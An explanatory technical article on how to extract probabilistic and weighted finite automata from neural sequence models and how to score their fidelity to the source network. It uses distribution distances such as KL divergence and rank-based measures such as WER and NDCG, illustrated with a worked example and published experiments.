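# Measuring how faithfully an extracted probabilistic automaton matches its source network

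## What is a probabilistic automaton extracted from a network, and what is fidelity?

A neural network trained on sequences can predict the next word of a sentence or the next reading of a sensor, but a person can learn very little by looking at its thousands or billions of numerical parameters. A probabilistic automaton does the same job with a finite set of states and a few probabilities attached to each. Automaton extraction means building such an automaton to imitate an existing network. A person can draw a small automaton and follow it by hand, and computer scientists have long had algorithms for minimising automata, comparing them and checking their properties. This helps people understand the network only if the automaton behaves like it. Fidelity is how closely the automaton's behaviour matches the network's, and researchers measure it in several ways that do not always agree.

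The source network is the network that the automaton imitates. In older work it is usually a recurrent network, which updates an internal state vector one symbol at a time. More recent work also uses transformers, which draw on all the earlier symbols at each step.

### Sequence models and automata

Comparing a network with an automaton requires only their inputs and outputs, not their internals. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, define a language model as a function from strings to probability distributions. The input is a prefix, meaning the symbols so far (possibly none). The output is the next-symbol distribution, which has one probability for each symbol of the alphabet and one for the end of the string. The function is defined for every prefix, including those that would never occur in practice. The two models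 can therefore agree or disagree at infinitely many points, and any practical score uses only a few thousand of them.

Some models instead map a complete string to a single number. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) calls these "classifiers" and calls models that give a distribution after each prefix "autoregressors". Converting between the two kinds of output is not hard in practice. For example, Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, query the network only for string probabilities and compute the next-symbol probabilities from those.

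The simplest automaton of interest is the probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA. It has a finite set of states, and each state has one next-symbol distribution and one successor state for each symbol. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, draw a small one over the symbols *a* and *b*. Its start state gives *a* probability 0.3 and *b* probability 0.7. After an *a* the automaton enters a state in which another *a* has probability 0.6 and the string ends with probability 0.4. After a *b* it enters a state in which the string continues with probability 0.8 and ends with probability 0.2. To score the string *aaa*, follow the only path there is and multiply:

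$$0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.0432.$$

The probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1 in this automaton, but this is not true of every PDFA. If we keep only the two most likely symbols in each state and rescale their probabilities, as is common when sampling from a large language model, the state after *b* loses its end symbol. Strings that begin with *b* then never end, so the probabilities of the finite strings add up to only 0.3, even though every next-symbol distribution still sums to 1.

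In a general probabilistic automaton a symbol can lead from one state to several, each with some probability, so a string can have many paths and its probability is the sum over all of them. A weighted finite automaton (WFA) goes further and drops the requirement that the weights be probabilities. It has a vector $\alpha$ of initial weights, a vector $\beta$ of final weights and one matrix $M_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$, and it gives the string $\sigma_1 \sigma_2 \cdots \sigma_m$ the value

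$$\alpha^\top M_{\sigma_1} M_{\sigma_2} \cdots M_{\sigma_m} \beta.$$

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write the same quantity as a sum over paths, with each path contributing the product of its weights. A PDFA is the special case in which only one path per string can have nonzero weight. Weighted automata are more expressive than PDFAs, but some of their weights, and even some string values, can be negative. Next-symbol predictions are also less direct, because the probability of the next symbol is the total value of all strings that continue the prefix with that symbol, divided by the total value of all strings that begin with the prefix.

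An automaton can sometimes match a network exactly. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019), in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove that a WFA with $n$ states computes the same functions of symbol strings as a type of recurrent network that has $n$ hidden units and updates its state by multiplying the input with the old state, with no nonlinearity afterwards. The networks people train in practice are nonlinear. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that such a network may reach an unbounded number of internal states, and so may produce an unbounded number of next-symbol distributions. A PDFA has only as many distributions as it has states, so some error is unavoidable in that case, and we still need to determine how large it is and where it occurs.

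### Three ways to build the automaton

The extraction method matters for scoring because it decides which parts of the network's behaviour the automaton had a chance to copy.

One way to extract an automaton is to cluster the network's outputs. Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, run a recurrent network over a dataset, record its output probabilities after each word (in their case probabilities of labels for the text), and group the outputs with k-means, an algorithm that places points around $k$ averages. Each group becomes a state, and its average becomes the state's output. They estimate the transitions by counting how often each word took the network from one group to another. Other researchers cluster the network's internal activations instead, but count transitions the same way. Both methods lack counts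 for any word that the data never show in a given state, which is common in natural language. One of Wei and colleagues' datasets has 20,317 distinct words in 205,927 words of text, and they estimate that the median word occurs about twice, so most rows of that word's transition matrix, which has one row per state, are empty. The simplest options are to fill these rows with zeros or uniform probabilities. Wei and colleagues instead borrow transitions from states with similar outputs, mixed with some probability of staying in the same state. Their rule gives better agreement with the network, but a filled row is still a guess, and test strings that resemble the original data will seldom check it.

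Spectral extraction starts from a table of string values called the Hankel matrix. The rows are prefixes, the columns are suffixes, and each cell holds the value the network gives to the prefix and suffix joined together. By a classical theorem, a WFA can compute a function if and only if the function's infinite table has finite rank, and that rank is the smallest number of states needed. Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, turn the theorem into a method. They choose a finite block of the table (between 300 and 800 prefixes and as many suffixes), fill it by querying the network, find the best approximation of a chosen rank, and derive the automaton's matrices from the factors. To choose the block, they generate strings by drawing symbols uniformly up to a maximum length, but note that one could also sample from the network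 or a dataset. Agarwal and colleagues apply the same construction to a one-layer transformer, using every string up to a maximum length $\theta$ as both a prefix and a suffix. This is thorough but takes a lot of computation, since with four symbols and $\theta = 5$ the table already has 1,365 rows and about 1.9 million cells. Strings longer than $2\theta + 1$ symbols play no part in the fit. When the cells hold probabilities of whole strings, the fit is also biased towards probable strings, because the low-rank approximation minimises squared error in those probabilities and a large relative error on an improbable string adds almost nothing to the total.

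Active learning builds the automaton by querying the network. Weiss and colleagues adapt L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning ordinary finite automata. Their version also keeps a table of prefixes and suffixes, but each cell holds the probability of the last symbol given everything before it. These conditional probabilities do not shrink towards zero as strings get longer. Two prefixes are candidates for the same state if corresponding entries in their rows differ by at most a tolerance $t$. This relation is not transitive. With $t = 0.1$, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.58 and 0.58 matches 0.66, but 0.50 does not match 0.66, so the algorithm has to choose how to group them. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine instead divide the range from 0 to 1 into fixed intervals and treat two distributions as equal when each symbol's probability falls in the same interval for both.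 This makes the grouping unique, but 0.499 and 0.501 can fall in different intervals. Weiss and colleagues had considered intervals and decided against them for roughly this reason.

The tolerance and the cut-offs for unlikely symbols affect the size of the extracted automaton. On one language from SPiCe, a sequence-prediction competition, the method of Weiss and colleagues with $t = 0.1$ stopped at an automaton with a single state. When they halved the tolerance and removed the cut-offs, it produced 152 states. The one-state automaton had passed the algorithm's own check, which samples strings (at most 500 in these experiments) and looks for a prefix after which the automaton and the network differ by more than $t$. In most runs, the algorithm did not add a prefix to its table if the network gave the prefix's last symbol a probability below 0.01, on the reasoning that the network had probably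 failed to learn a probability of zero. This sensibly keeps the table smaller, but it also deliberately leaves out some of the network's rarer behaviour.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity measures how closely the automaton matches the source network, while accuracy measures how closely it matches data, or the true grammar where one is known. An automaton can do well on either measure and badly on the other. For example, if the network learned the language badly, a faithful automaton has to reproduce its mistakes.

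Ayache and colleagues trained networks on 48 artificial languages from the PAutomaC competition, whose organisers had published the machine that generated each language. This let them compare each extracted automaton with its network, and compare both with the true machine. They accepted some mediocre networks because they expected each automaton to be as good or as bad as the network it came from. Weiss and colleagues scored their automata only against the networks.

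A match between an extracted automaton and the true grammar is poor evidence about what a trained network does, so it should be kept separate from fidelity to the network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an experiment on small transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a visible symbol from each. The experiment clustered the transformers' activations into four states, counted the transitions between them, and compared the result with the true transition probabilities using KL divergence. This is the expected extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when outcomes come from another, and zero is perfect. When the visible symbols revealed the most about the hidden state, the trained transformers scored 0.114, against 0.379 for shuffled state labels. Untrained transformers scored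 0.120, because their activations already carried enough information about the visible symbols for clustering to find the states. The procedure can therefore recover much of the right grammar from a network that has learned nothing.

### The general form of a score

Most of the scores in use compare next-symbol distributions prefix by prefix and take an average. Write $N(u)$ for the source network's next-symbol distribution after the prefix $u$, and $A(u)$ for the automaton's. The score is then

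$$\sum_u \mu(u)\, d\big(N(u), A(u)\big).$$

Here $d$ is a measure of disagreement between two distributions, and $\mu$ is the test distribution, which gives each prefix its weight. (Some scores have the same form but measure agreement, so higher is better.) Nobody can sum over all prefixes, so in practice $\mu$ is a sampling rule and the score is an unweighted average over the sample. Weiss and colleagues drew strings from the network and, for one of their scores, collected prefixes until they had 2,000. If every prefix of every sampled string is included, a prefix's weight is proportional to the probability that a string from the network begins with it. Ayache and colleagues used two sets of strings for each language, the competition's test strings and 2,000 strings sampled from the network, so as not to depend on either source alone.

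Every such score depends on the choice of disagreement measure $d$ and test distribution $\mu$, neither of which is determined by the automaton or the network. Two researchers can correctly report quite different fidelity for the same pair of models, even if they differ only in test distribution. Fidelity scores for stand-ins that are not automata depend on the same choices. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes replacement models, more interpretable substitutes for parts of a language model, and reports that the smallest one had the same most likely next token as the original 98.7% of the time. Here $d$ is whether the top choice changes, and $\mu$ is a set of 50 prompts for each stage of the task. The paper also reports an average KL divergence on the prompts, which uses a different $d$ with the same $\mu$.

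### An example to score

We can compare the scores on equal terms using an invented example. The alphabet has two symbols, *a* and *b*, and the network's prefixes fall into three contexts. The network gives the same next-symbol distribution for every prefix in a context. The second column shows the test distribution, which is the share of test positions in each context.

| Context | Share of positions | Network (*a*, *b*, end) | Automaton (*a*, *b*, end) |
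|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 |

The automaton has only two states. One represents context 2, where its probabilities are close to the network's but rank *a* and *b* in the opposite order. The other represents both context 1 and context 3, so those rows have identical automaton columns. This shared state approximates context 1 decently but is badly wrong in context 3, where the network gives *b* almost all the probability and the automaton still rates *a* as more likely. A query learner with a tolerance of 0.1 would have separated the two contexts if it had compared them, so this kind of error arises when an extraction method skips a rare prefix or fills in a transition it never observed.

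## How far apart are the next-symbol distributions?

The most direct way to score the example automaton is to measure how far its next-symbol distribution is from the network's in each context. Several distances are commonly used. Context 3 is the worst match under all of them, but how much it affects the score depends on the distance.

### Four distances

Write $N$ and $A$ for the network's and the automaton's next-symbol distributions after one fixed prefix. Total variation distance is half the sum of their absolute differences:

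$$\mathrm{TV}(N, A) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\sigma} |N(\sigma) - A(\sigma)|,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all the symbols and the end of the string. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no outcome is possible under both. It is also the largest difference in the probability that the two models give to any set of outcomes, such as "the next symbol is a vowel". The largest single-symbol difference, $\max_\sigma |N(\sigma) - A(\sigma)|$, is simpler and looks only at outcomes one at a time. In the example the two measures are equal in every context, because the automaton's only error is to move some probability between *a* and *b*. With a larger alphabet they can be very different.

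KL divergence from the network to the automaton is

$$\mathrm{KL}(N \| A) = \sum_{\sigma} N(\sigma) \ln \frac{N(\sigma)}{A(\sigma)},$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Each log ratio has the network's probability as its weight, so the result is large when the automaton gives too little probability to a symbol that is likely under the network. The divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(A \| N)$, is large when the automaton gives a lot of probability to a symbol that is unlikely under the network. The automaton makes both mistakes in context 3. It gives *b* 0.35 instead of 0.85, which is too low by a factor of 2.4, and *a* 0.55 instead of 0.05, which is too high by a factor of 11. The second factor is much bigger, so the divergence from automaton to network is the larger of the two.

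Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry of KL divergence by averaging $\mathrm{KL}(N \| M)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(A \| M)$, where $M = (N + A)/2$ is the midpoint of the network's distribution $N$ and the automaton's distribution $A$. It never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.693 nats.

The means in this table weight each context by its share of test positions.

| Distance | Context 1 (90%) | Context 2 (9%) | Context 3 (1%) | Mean | Part of the mean from context 3 |
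|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.055 | 9% |
| KL, network to automaton | 0.0060 | 0.0080 | 0.634 | 0.0124 | 51% |
| KL, automaton to network | 0.0061 | 0.0080 | 1.008 | 0.0163 | 62% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0015 | 0.0020 | 0.176 | 0.0033 | 53% |

The mean total variation is 0.055, barely above its value in context 1, and would fall only to 0.050 if the automaton matched the network perfectly in context 3. KL divergence is more sensitive to context 3 because, for small errors, it grows roughly with the square of the error. Context 3 is 10 times worse than context 1 in total variation but over 100 times worse in KL divergence, so it contributes about half of the mean KL divergence despite making up only 1% of the positions.

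Readers cannot tell from a mean of 0.0124 nats that a bad context exists. The mean would be about the same if every position were like context 1 and the automaton moved 0.073 of probability from *a* to *b* rather than 0.05, but the automaton would then be only mildly wrong everywhere. A worst-case score, here a total variation of 0.50, distinguishes the two situations. However, the worst case ranges over infinitely many prefixes, so the largest distance in a sample is only a lower bound on it.

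### Zeros and smoothing

A trained network usually ends in a softmax, a function that gives every symbol a positive probability. An automaton built by counting can easily give some symbols probability zero. If it does so for a symbol that the network might produce, $\mathrm{KL}(N \| A)$ is infinite at that prefix, and one such prefix makes the mean over the test set infinite. The same symbol contributes nothing to $\mathrm{KL}(A \| N)$, because it is weighted by the automaton's probability, which is zero. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite whichever model has the zero.

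The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces the zeros with a small positive floor and rescales the other probabilities. This makes the score finite, but its value then depends on the floor. If a symbol has probability 0.01 under the network and zero under the automaton, a floor of 0.001 makes it add $0.01 \ln 10$, or 0.023 nats, to the divergence. A floor of $10^{-12}$ makes it add 0.23 nats, ten times as much, although the total variation hardly changes and the two smoothed automata are almost indistinguishable in use. A high floor also distorts the distribution when there are many symbols. With 500 unseen symbols, a floor of 0.001 takes up half of the total probability. A KL score for a smoothed automaton therefore means little unless the floor is reported with it.

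Smoothing does not help with weighted automata whose values can be negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. For this reason, Weiss and colleagues compared their PDFAs with automata from spectral extraction by scoring the models' top choices and rankings rather than using probabilistic measures such as perplexity.

### What a tolerance guarantees

Weiss and colleagues group prefixes using a tolerance $t$, which limits one of these distances. They call the distance total variation, but their formula gives the largest difference in probability for any single symbol.

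The largest single-symbol difference can be small even when the total variation is large, if there are many symbols. Suppose there are 100, and the network spreads its probability evenly over the first 50 while the automaton does the same over the other 50. Every symbol has probability 0.02 under one model and zero under the other, so the largest single-symbol difference is 0.02. The total variation is half of $100 \times 0.02$, which is 1, the maximum. A learner that tolerates single-symbol differences up to $t = 0.1$ would treat the two distributions as equal, even though the models can never produce the same next symbol.

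With $n$ possible outcomes, total variation can be up to $n/2$ times the largest single-symbol difference. At a tolerance of 0.1, two models can disagree completely over 20 outcomes, if one gives probability 0.1 to each of ten outcomes and the other gives 0.1 to each of the remaining ten. Six of the ten SPiCe languages in the experiments had at least 20 symbols. The maximum total variation is lower when the network puts most of its probability on a few symbols, so the actual errors may well have been much smaller, but the tolerance does not rule out large ones.

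In their first experiments, Weiss and colleagues set $t$ to one divided by the number of symbols. In the 100-symbol example, this gives 0.01, which is small enough to distinguish the two distributions. They moved to 0.1 after finding that it often separated states well even with larger alphabets. A conference reviewer asked why they had chosen 0.1, and why they used total variation rather than KL divergence. The published advice is to start with a large tolerance and reduce it if the algorithm finishes too quickly. This is a sensible way to get an automaton of useful size, but it doesn't establish how much error is acceptable.

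For every prefix $u$ in the algorithm's table, the automaton's probability for each next symbol is guaranteed to be within the tolerance $t$ of the network's, even if the user stops the algorithm early. The algorithm groups these prefixes so that the network's distributions after them are all within $t$ of each other, and gives each group's state a weighted average of those distributions. Every distribution in the average for $u$'s group is within $t$ of the network's distribution after $u$, so the average is too.

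Extending this to all prefixes would take an equivalence check, which either confirms that the models are within $t$ everywhere or returns a prefix after which they are not. Nobody has such a check for a trained recurrent network in practice, so the algorithm samples strings instead. In the three-context example, the string ends at each position with probability 0.1, so 500 strings from the network contain about 5,000 positions. About 50 of them fall in context 3, so sampling would almost certainly find the error. If context 3 came up only once in 100,000 positions, sampling would miss the error about 95% of the time.

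For most of the SPiCe languages, the algorithm never passed the sampled check. On seven of the ten, it returned an automaton with at least 4,987 states, when the table was limited to 5,000 prefixes. Nearly every prefix had its own state, so the guarantee covered little more than copying the table correctly.

### Groups that depend on the order of merging

The tolerance relation is not transitive, so the choice of groups is not only arbitrary but can also change the number of states in the automaton. Carrasco and colleagues, in their work on congruences, give an example with three states whose probabilities of continuing are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. At $t = 0.15$ the middle state can join either neighbour but not both. One choice produces an automaton with two states, while the other produces three because the states that looked mergeable have successors in different groups.

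In their second example, the only symbol is *a*, and the network's probability of another *a* is 0.4 after strings of certain special lengths and 0.6 after all others. The gaps between special lengths keep growing, as in 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. An automaton with a single state that always gives *a* probability 0.5 is always off by 0.1, so it satisfies the tolerance everywhere. But a learner that groups prefixes by tolerance needs the members of a group to stay within 0.15 of each other after every continuation, and no two strings of different special lengths do. For example, adding three *a*s to strings of lengths 4 and 7 gives lengths 7 and 10, and only 7 is special. The learner would therefore need infinitely many groups and could never arrive at the one-state automaton.

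The alternative is to use an equivalence relation, which is transitive. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues proposed one in *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (2022) that sorts probabilities into fixed intervals. With $\kappa$ equal intervals, equivalent distributions differ by at most $1/\kappa$ on any symbol, so ten intervals are at least as strict as a tolerance of 0.1. On randomly generated PDFAs, their algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than a tolerance-based one similar to that of Weiss and colleagues. Because these targets were finite automata, an adaptation of a standard algorithm for comparing automata could truly check equivalence. No such check is available for a neural network, whether the comparison uses a tolerance or intervals.

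Carrasco and colleagues generalise the method to any equivalence between distributions. Two distributions can count as equal if they have the same $r$ most likely symbols, in the same order or in any order, or if they have the same support (the set of outcomes with nonzero probability). In the three-context example, ten intervals distinguish all the network's contexts. If only the most likely symbol matters, contexts 1 and 2 have equal distributions, because *a* is the most likely symbol in both. If only the support matters, all three contexts have equal distributions. An automaton can therefore match the network perfectly by one standard and poorly by another. For example, suppose the network gives *a* probability 0.98, the automaton gives it 0.34, and each splits the remainder evenly between the other two outcomes. Both have the same most likely symbol, but their total variation distance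 is 0.64.

The equivalence also allows any distribution from the right class in each state. The resulting automata are all equal by the learner's standard, but their total variation and KL scores can differ.

### Language models with real zeros

Carrasco and colleagues, in their work on constrained language models, apply this approach to GPT-2. They restrict its output with a second automaton that specifies which symbols may come next, and sometimes keep only the two most likely of those. The constrained network therefore assigns some symbols a probability of exactly zero. Their equivalence relation requires next-symbol distributions to have equal supports, and ignores any prefix that the constrained network cannot produce. Equal supports make KL divergence finite in both directions, so no smoothing is necessary. The new algorithm also skips impossible strings, and on random PDFAs with 1,000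 states it ran about 24 times faster than the standard version, which explores them.

One experiment permits the ten digits as symbols and uses 100 intervals. With 11 possible outcomes, counting the end of the string, equality at every prefix would limit total variation to 0.055. Another experiment permits GPT-2's 994 numeric tokens, and the same 100 intervals give no useful limit because any two distributions with the same support and all probabilities below 0.01 count as equal. The researchers also capped learning time at 30 seconds in the first experiment and 300 seconds in the second, so a finished automaton may not match GPT-2 at every prefix, even by the learner's definition of equality.

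GPT-2 predicts tokens, which are often fragments of words, while the automaton's symbols may be whole words. The method therefore computes a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Those tokens depend on a setting that adds a space before each word. For example, "medicine" is one token with the space and three without it. After "The man was trained in", the two most likely subjects are medicine (0.57) and engineering (0.43) with the space, but art (0.72) and math (0.28) without it. These distributions have no subject in common, so the total variation between them is 1, the maximum. An automaton that matched GPT-2 perfectly under one setting would therefore be at the maximum distance from it under the other for this prompt, so a fidelity score needs to be reported with the setting used.

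### Choosing the probabilities to minimise KL divergence

An automaton can also be fitted by minimising a distance. In *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021) take the states and transitions as given and look for the probabilities that minimise KL divergence from the source model. They define the divergence over whole strings, but it equals the sum of the next-symbol divergences at each prefix, weighted by the probability that the source produces that prefix.

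Their method has two steps. The counting step samples strings from the network and runs each one through the automaton. At every position, it adds the network's whole next-symbol distribution to a running total for the automaton's current state. An older method, which they trace to Deoras and colleagues, trains an ordinary n-gram model (one that predicts from the last few words) on the sampled text, so it uses only the symbol sampled at each position and discards the rest of the distribution.

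The optimisation step turns the totals into probabilities. In the simplest case it only has to divide each total by the sum for its state. With unlimited samples, the probability of $\sigma$ in state $q$ is

$$A_q(\sigma) = \frac{\sum_{u} P(u)\, N(\sigma \mid u)}{\sum_{u} P(u)},$$

where both sums run over all prefixes $u$ that lead to $q$, $P(u)$ is the probability that a string from the network begins with $u$, and $N(\sigma \mid u)$ is the network's probability of $\sigma$ after $u$. Weiss and colleagues use the same weighted average in their states, but only over the prefixes in the table.

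In the three-context example, with the network's own shares of positions, this rule gives the state shared by contexts 1 and 3 the probabilities 0.594, 0.306 and 0.100. The state for context 2 gets exactly the network's distribution. The mean KL divergence falls from 0.0124 to 0.0075 nats, and the mean total variation from 0.055 to 0.011. But in context 3 the KL divergence rises from 0.634 to 0.745 nats and the total variation from 0.50 to 0.54, because the best average fit moves the shared state closer to context 1, which is much more common. Avoiding this would require a separate state for context 3.

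The optimisation is harder for automata with failure transitions, which the automaton follows when it has no transition for the next symbol. Language models use these to fall back from a long history to a shorter one, which saves a great deal of space. The probabilities at one state then affect those at the states that fall back to it, and there is no general formula for the minimum. Suresh and colleagues instead use an iterative procedure that keeps every probability above a small floor. It converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. As a check, they took a source that was already an automaton and fitted a copy with the same states. With exact counting, the copy had the same perplexity as the source on test text. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss per word, so lower is better.)

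The main experiment used a recurrent network trained on English broadcast news, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 words and a test perplexity of 60.5. An n-gram automaton trained directly on the news text had a perplexity of 144.4. Keeping that automaton's states and transitions but fitting its probabilities to 32 million sentences from the network lowered the perplexity to 140.8. The older method of training an n-gram model on the network's samples gave 151.8, which is worse than training on the news text directly.

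These figures measure accuracy on news text, although the fitting step targets fidelity to the network. The fall from 144.4 to 140.8 shows that the network's predictions helped the automaton. The gap between 140.8 and 60.5 is 0.84 nats per word on sentences that people wrote. Estimating the KL divergence that the method minimises would instead require comparing the two models' log-loss on strings generated by the network.

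Suresh and colleagues also looked for what caused the remaining gap. They fitted the automaton's probabilities to the test text itself, which no fair method could do, and reached a perplexity of 121.1. If their procedure found the true minimum, no other probabilities could do better with those states and transitions. When they instead built a larger set of states and transitions from the test text and fitted the probabilities to the network, the perplexity fell to 81, so the automaton's structure accounted for most of the loss.

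## Do the automaton and the network choose and rank the same next symbols?

Distances between distributions need a probability for every symbol from both models. Scores based on choices and rankings need only each model's most likely next symbol or the order of its top few. They therefore work for automata whose outputs are not probabilities, and they suit uses in which only the top prediction matters, such as autocompletion. However, they cannot detect when two models rank the symbols identically but give them very different probabilities.

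### Word error rate

For extracted automata, word error rate (WER) is the share of positions at which the two models' most likely next symbols differ. In speech recognition, WER is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn a transcript into the reference text, divided by the length of the reference, and it can exceed 1. The version for automata doesn't require aligning two sequences, because both models receive the same prefix at every position, regardless of their earlier predictions.

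Because WER scores each position separately, two models can have a low WER and still rarely agree on a whole string. If a WER of 0.10 came from disagreements scattered at random, the models would agree at every position of a ten-symbol string only 35% of the time.

WER compares the automaton with the network's top choice, which often differs from the next symbol in the test string. In the three-context example, the network's top choice would be wrong at 41% of positions in strings sampled from the network, because even in the most common context the most probable symbol has a probability of only 0.60.

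The example automaton has a WER of 0.10 because its top choice differs from the network's in context 2, which has 9% of the positions, and in context 3, which has 1%. In context 2 the network's top two symbols are nearly tied, with a probability of 0.48 for *a* and 0.42 for *b*. The error in context 3 is serious, since the network gives *b* 17 times the probability of *a*, but it adds only 0.01 to the WER. Anyone who used WER to decide what to repair would start with context 2, which would lower the score to 0.01 but leave the serious error in place.

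### NDCG

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) takes account of how much the network prefers one symbol to another. Let $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be the automaton's top $k$ symbols after a prefix, and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ the network's. Then

$$\mathrm{NDCG}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} N(a_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} N(b_i)/\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $N$ is the network's next-symbol distribution. Each symbol on the automaton's list earns its probability under the network, multiplied by a weight that falls from 1 in first place to 0.631 in second, 0.5 in third, 0.431 in fourth and 0.387 in fifth. The denominator is what the network's own list would earn, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The score for a test set is the average over its prefixes.

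The measure came to automaton extraction from the SPiCe competition. Entrants learned from a set of strings and then submitted five candidate next symbols, in order, for each test prefix (Balle, Eyraud and colleagues, 2016, *Results of the Sequence PredIction ChallengE (SPiCe)*). The rules in SPiCe's *Sequence PredIction ChallengE* allowed the end of the string as a candidate and counted a repeated symbol only at its first place, so entrants gained nothing by repeating one. The organisers wanted a task that suited many kinds of method, including classifiers, according to the slides *Results of the Sequence Prediction Competition (SPiCe)* (Balle, Eyraud and colleagues, 2016), and almost any method can produce a ranking.

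SPiCe measured accuracy, so its scores are not comparable with fidelity scores that use the same formula. For artificial languages, the organisers put the true next-symbol distribution in place of $N$. For real data they did not know it, so they gave probability 1 to the symbol that came next. The score for a prefix was then the weight for that symbol's place on the list, or zero if it was missing. Under this rule, even a perfect model averages less than 1. In context 1, for example, a model with exactly the right probabilities would average $0.60 + 0.30 \times 0.631 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.839$. The winning team averaged about 0.70 over the 15 problems. When the reference is a network, its whole distribution is available, so a faithful automaton can reach 1.

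| Score | Context 1 (90%) | Context 2 (9%) | Context 3 (1%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different top choice (WER) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| NDCG, $k = 1$ | 1 | 0.875 | 0.059 | 0.979 |
| NDCG, $k = 2$ | 1 | 0.970 | 0.642 | 0.994 |
| NDCG, $k = 3$ | 1 | 0.972 | 0.678 | 0.994 |

NDCG correctly penalizes the error in context 3 more than the error in context 2. With $k = 2$, context 2 loses 0.030, while context 3 loses 0.358 and accounts for 57% of the total loss despite its small share of positions. But the mean NDCG is 0.994, close to the maximum of 1, even though the automaton gets one of the three contexts badly wrong.

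A larger $k$ penalizes ranking mistakes less. In context 3 the automaton puts *b* second instead of first, so it gets no credit for *b* with $k = 1$ but gets 63% of *b*'s probability with $k = 2$. Once $k$ is at least the number of possible outcomes, every outcome is on the list and an automaton can lose points only for the order. One SPiCe language has five possible outcomes (four symbols and the end of the string), so the competition's $k = 5$ covers them all. An automaton that listed them in random order would score at least 0.59 on average, because the five weights average 0.59 and the denominator cannot exceed 1. An NDCG of 0.6 is therefore poor for that language, but might be respectable for one with 60 symbols.

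WER and NDCG use the automaton's probabilities only to sort the symbols. Suppose that after some prefix the network gives *a* probability 0.90, *b* 0.10 and the end of the string almost zero, while the automaton gives *a* 0.51, the end 0.49 and *b* zero. The WER is zero because the top choices agree, and NDCG with $k = 2$ is 0.93, even though the automaton would stop there about half the time and the network almost never would.

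*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) objects to scores based on next-symbol accuracy in general, because they treat a language model, which is a probability distribution, as a kind of classifier. Its experiments train networks on strings from randomly generated PDFAs and measure the KL divergence between network and automaton directly. That is the better choice when both models give probabilities, but a weighted automaton from spectral extraction may not give them.

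### Negative weights

A WFA's probability for a next symbol is a ratio whose denominator is the same for every symbol, so the symbols can be ranked by sorting the numerators, with any negative ones at the bottom. This avoids taking logarithms or dividing by a total that might be negative or close to zero.

To compute perplexity, Ayache and colleagues had to replace every negative string value with $10^{-30}$, while NDCG needed no adjustment. In the automata with the best perplexity on the PAutomaC test strings, at least 30% of the values were negative for nine languages, with a maximum of 41%. For eight of those nine languages, even the best NDCG with $k = 5$ across all settings was below 0.72, and the lowest of these best scores was 0.44.

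### Other measures of rank agreement

Kendall's tau is the share of outcome pairs that the two models order the same way minus the share that they order differently. It runs from −1 to 1. In context 2 the models disagree on one pair out of three, so tau is 0.33, and in context 3 they disagree on two, so it is −0.33. Tau doesn't depend on how strongly the network prefers one outcome to another, so the near-tie lowers tau half as much per position as the serious error and causes 82% of the total loss. Tau is also a poor fit for large vocabularies. With 50,000 tokens, only 0.4% of pairs include one of the network's 100 most likely tokens, so the score mostly reflects the order of tokens that neither model is likely to produce.

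Rank-biased overlap gives the most weight to the top of the list. It computes the fraction of the top $d$ symbols that the two lists share at each depth $d$, then averages these fractions with weights that shrink by a constant factor from one depth to the next. With a factor of 0.5, it gives 0.50 in context 2 and 0.375 in context 3. It also ignores the probabilities, so it hardly distinguishes the near-tie from the serious error. NDCG is more useful for comparing an automaton with a network because it uses the network's probabilities, which are available.

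### The experiments of Weiss and colleagues

Weiss and colleagues used WER and NDCG to compare four extraction methods on 20 source networks. All were small two-layer LSTMs, with 20 to 100 hidden units per layer. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control how long information stays in its internal state. Ten of the networks learned SPiCe languages from the competition's training strings. Seven learned probabilistic versions of the Tomita grammars, a standard set of tiny languages over 0 and 1. The other three learned languages that Weiss and colleagues designed to need an unlimited history.

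The first method was Weiss and colleagues' own query learner. The second was the spectral method of Ayache and colleagues, usually with 1,000 prefixes and 1,000 suffixes. The other two, ALERGIA and an n-gram model, learned from strings sampled from the network, 5 million for each SPiCe language. ALERGIA, an algorithm from 1994, merges states that seem to behave alike based on frequencies in the sample. An n-gram model counts which symbols follow each sequence of $n-1$ symbols. It is also a PDFA, with one state for each recent history, and Weiss and colleagues tried every $n$ up to 6. For the spectral and n-gram models, they report the best score over all the sizes they tried, which slightly favours these methods.

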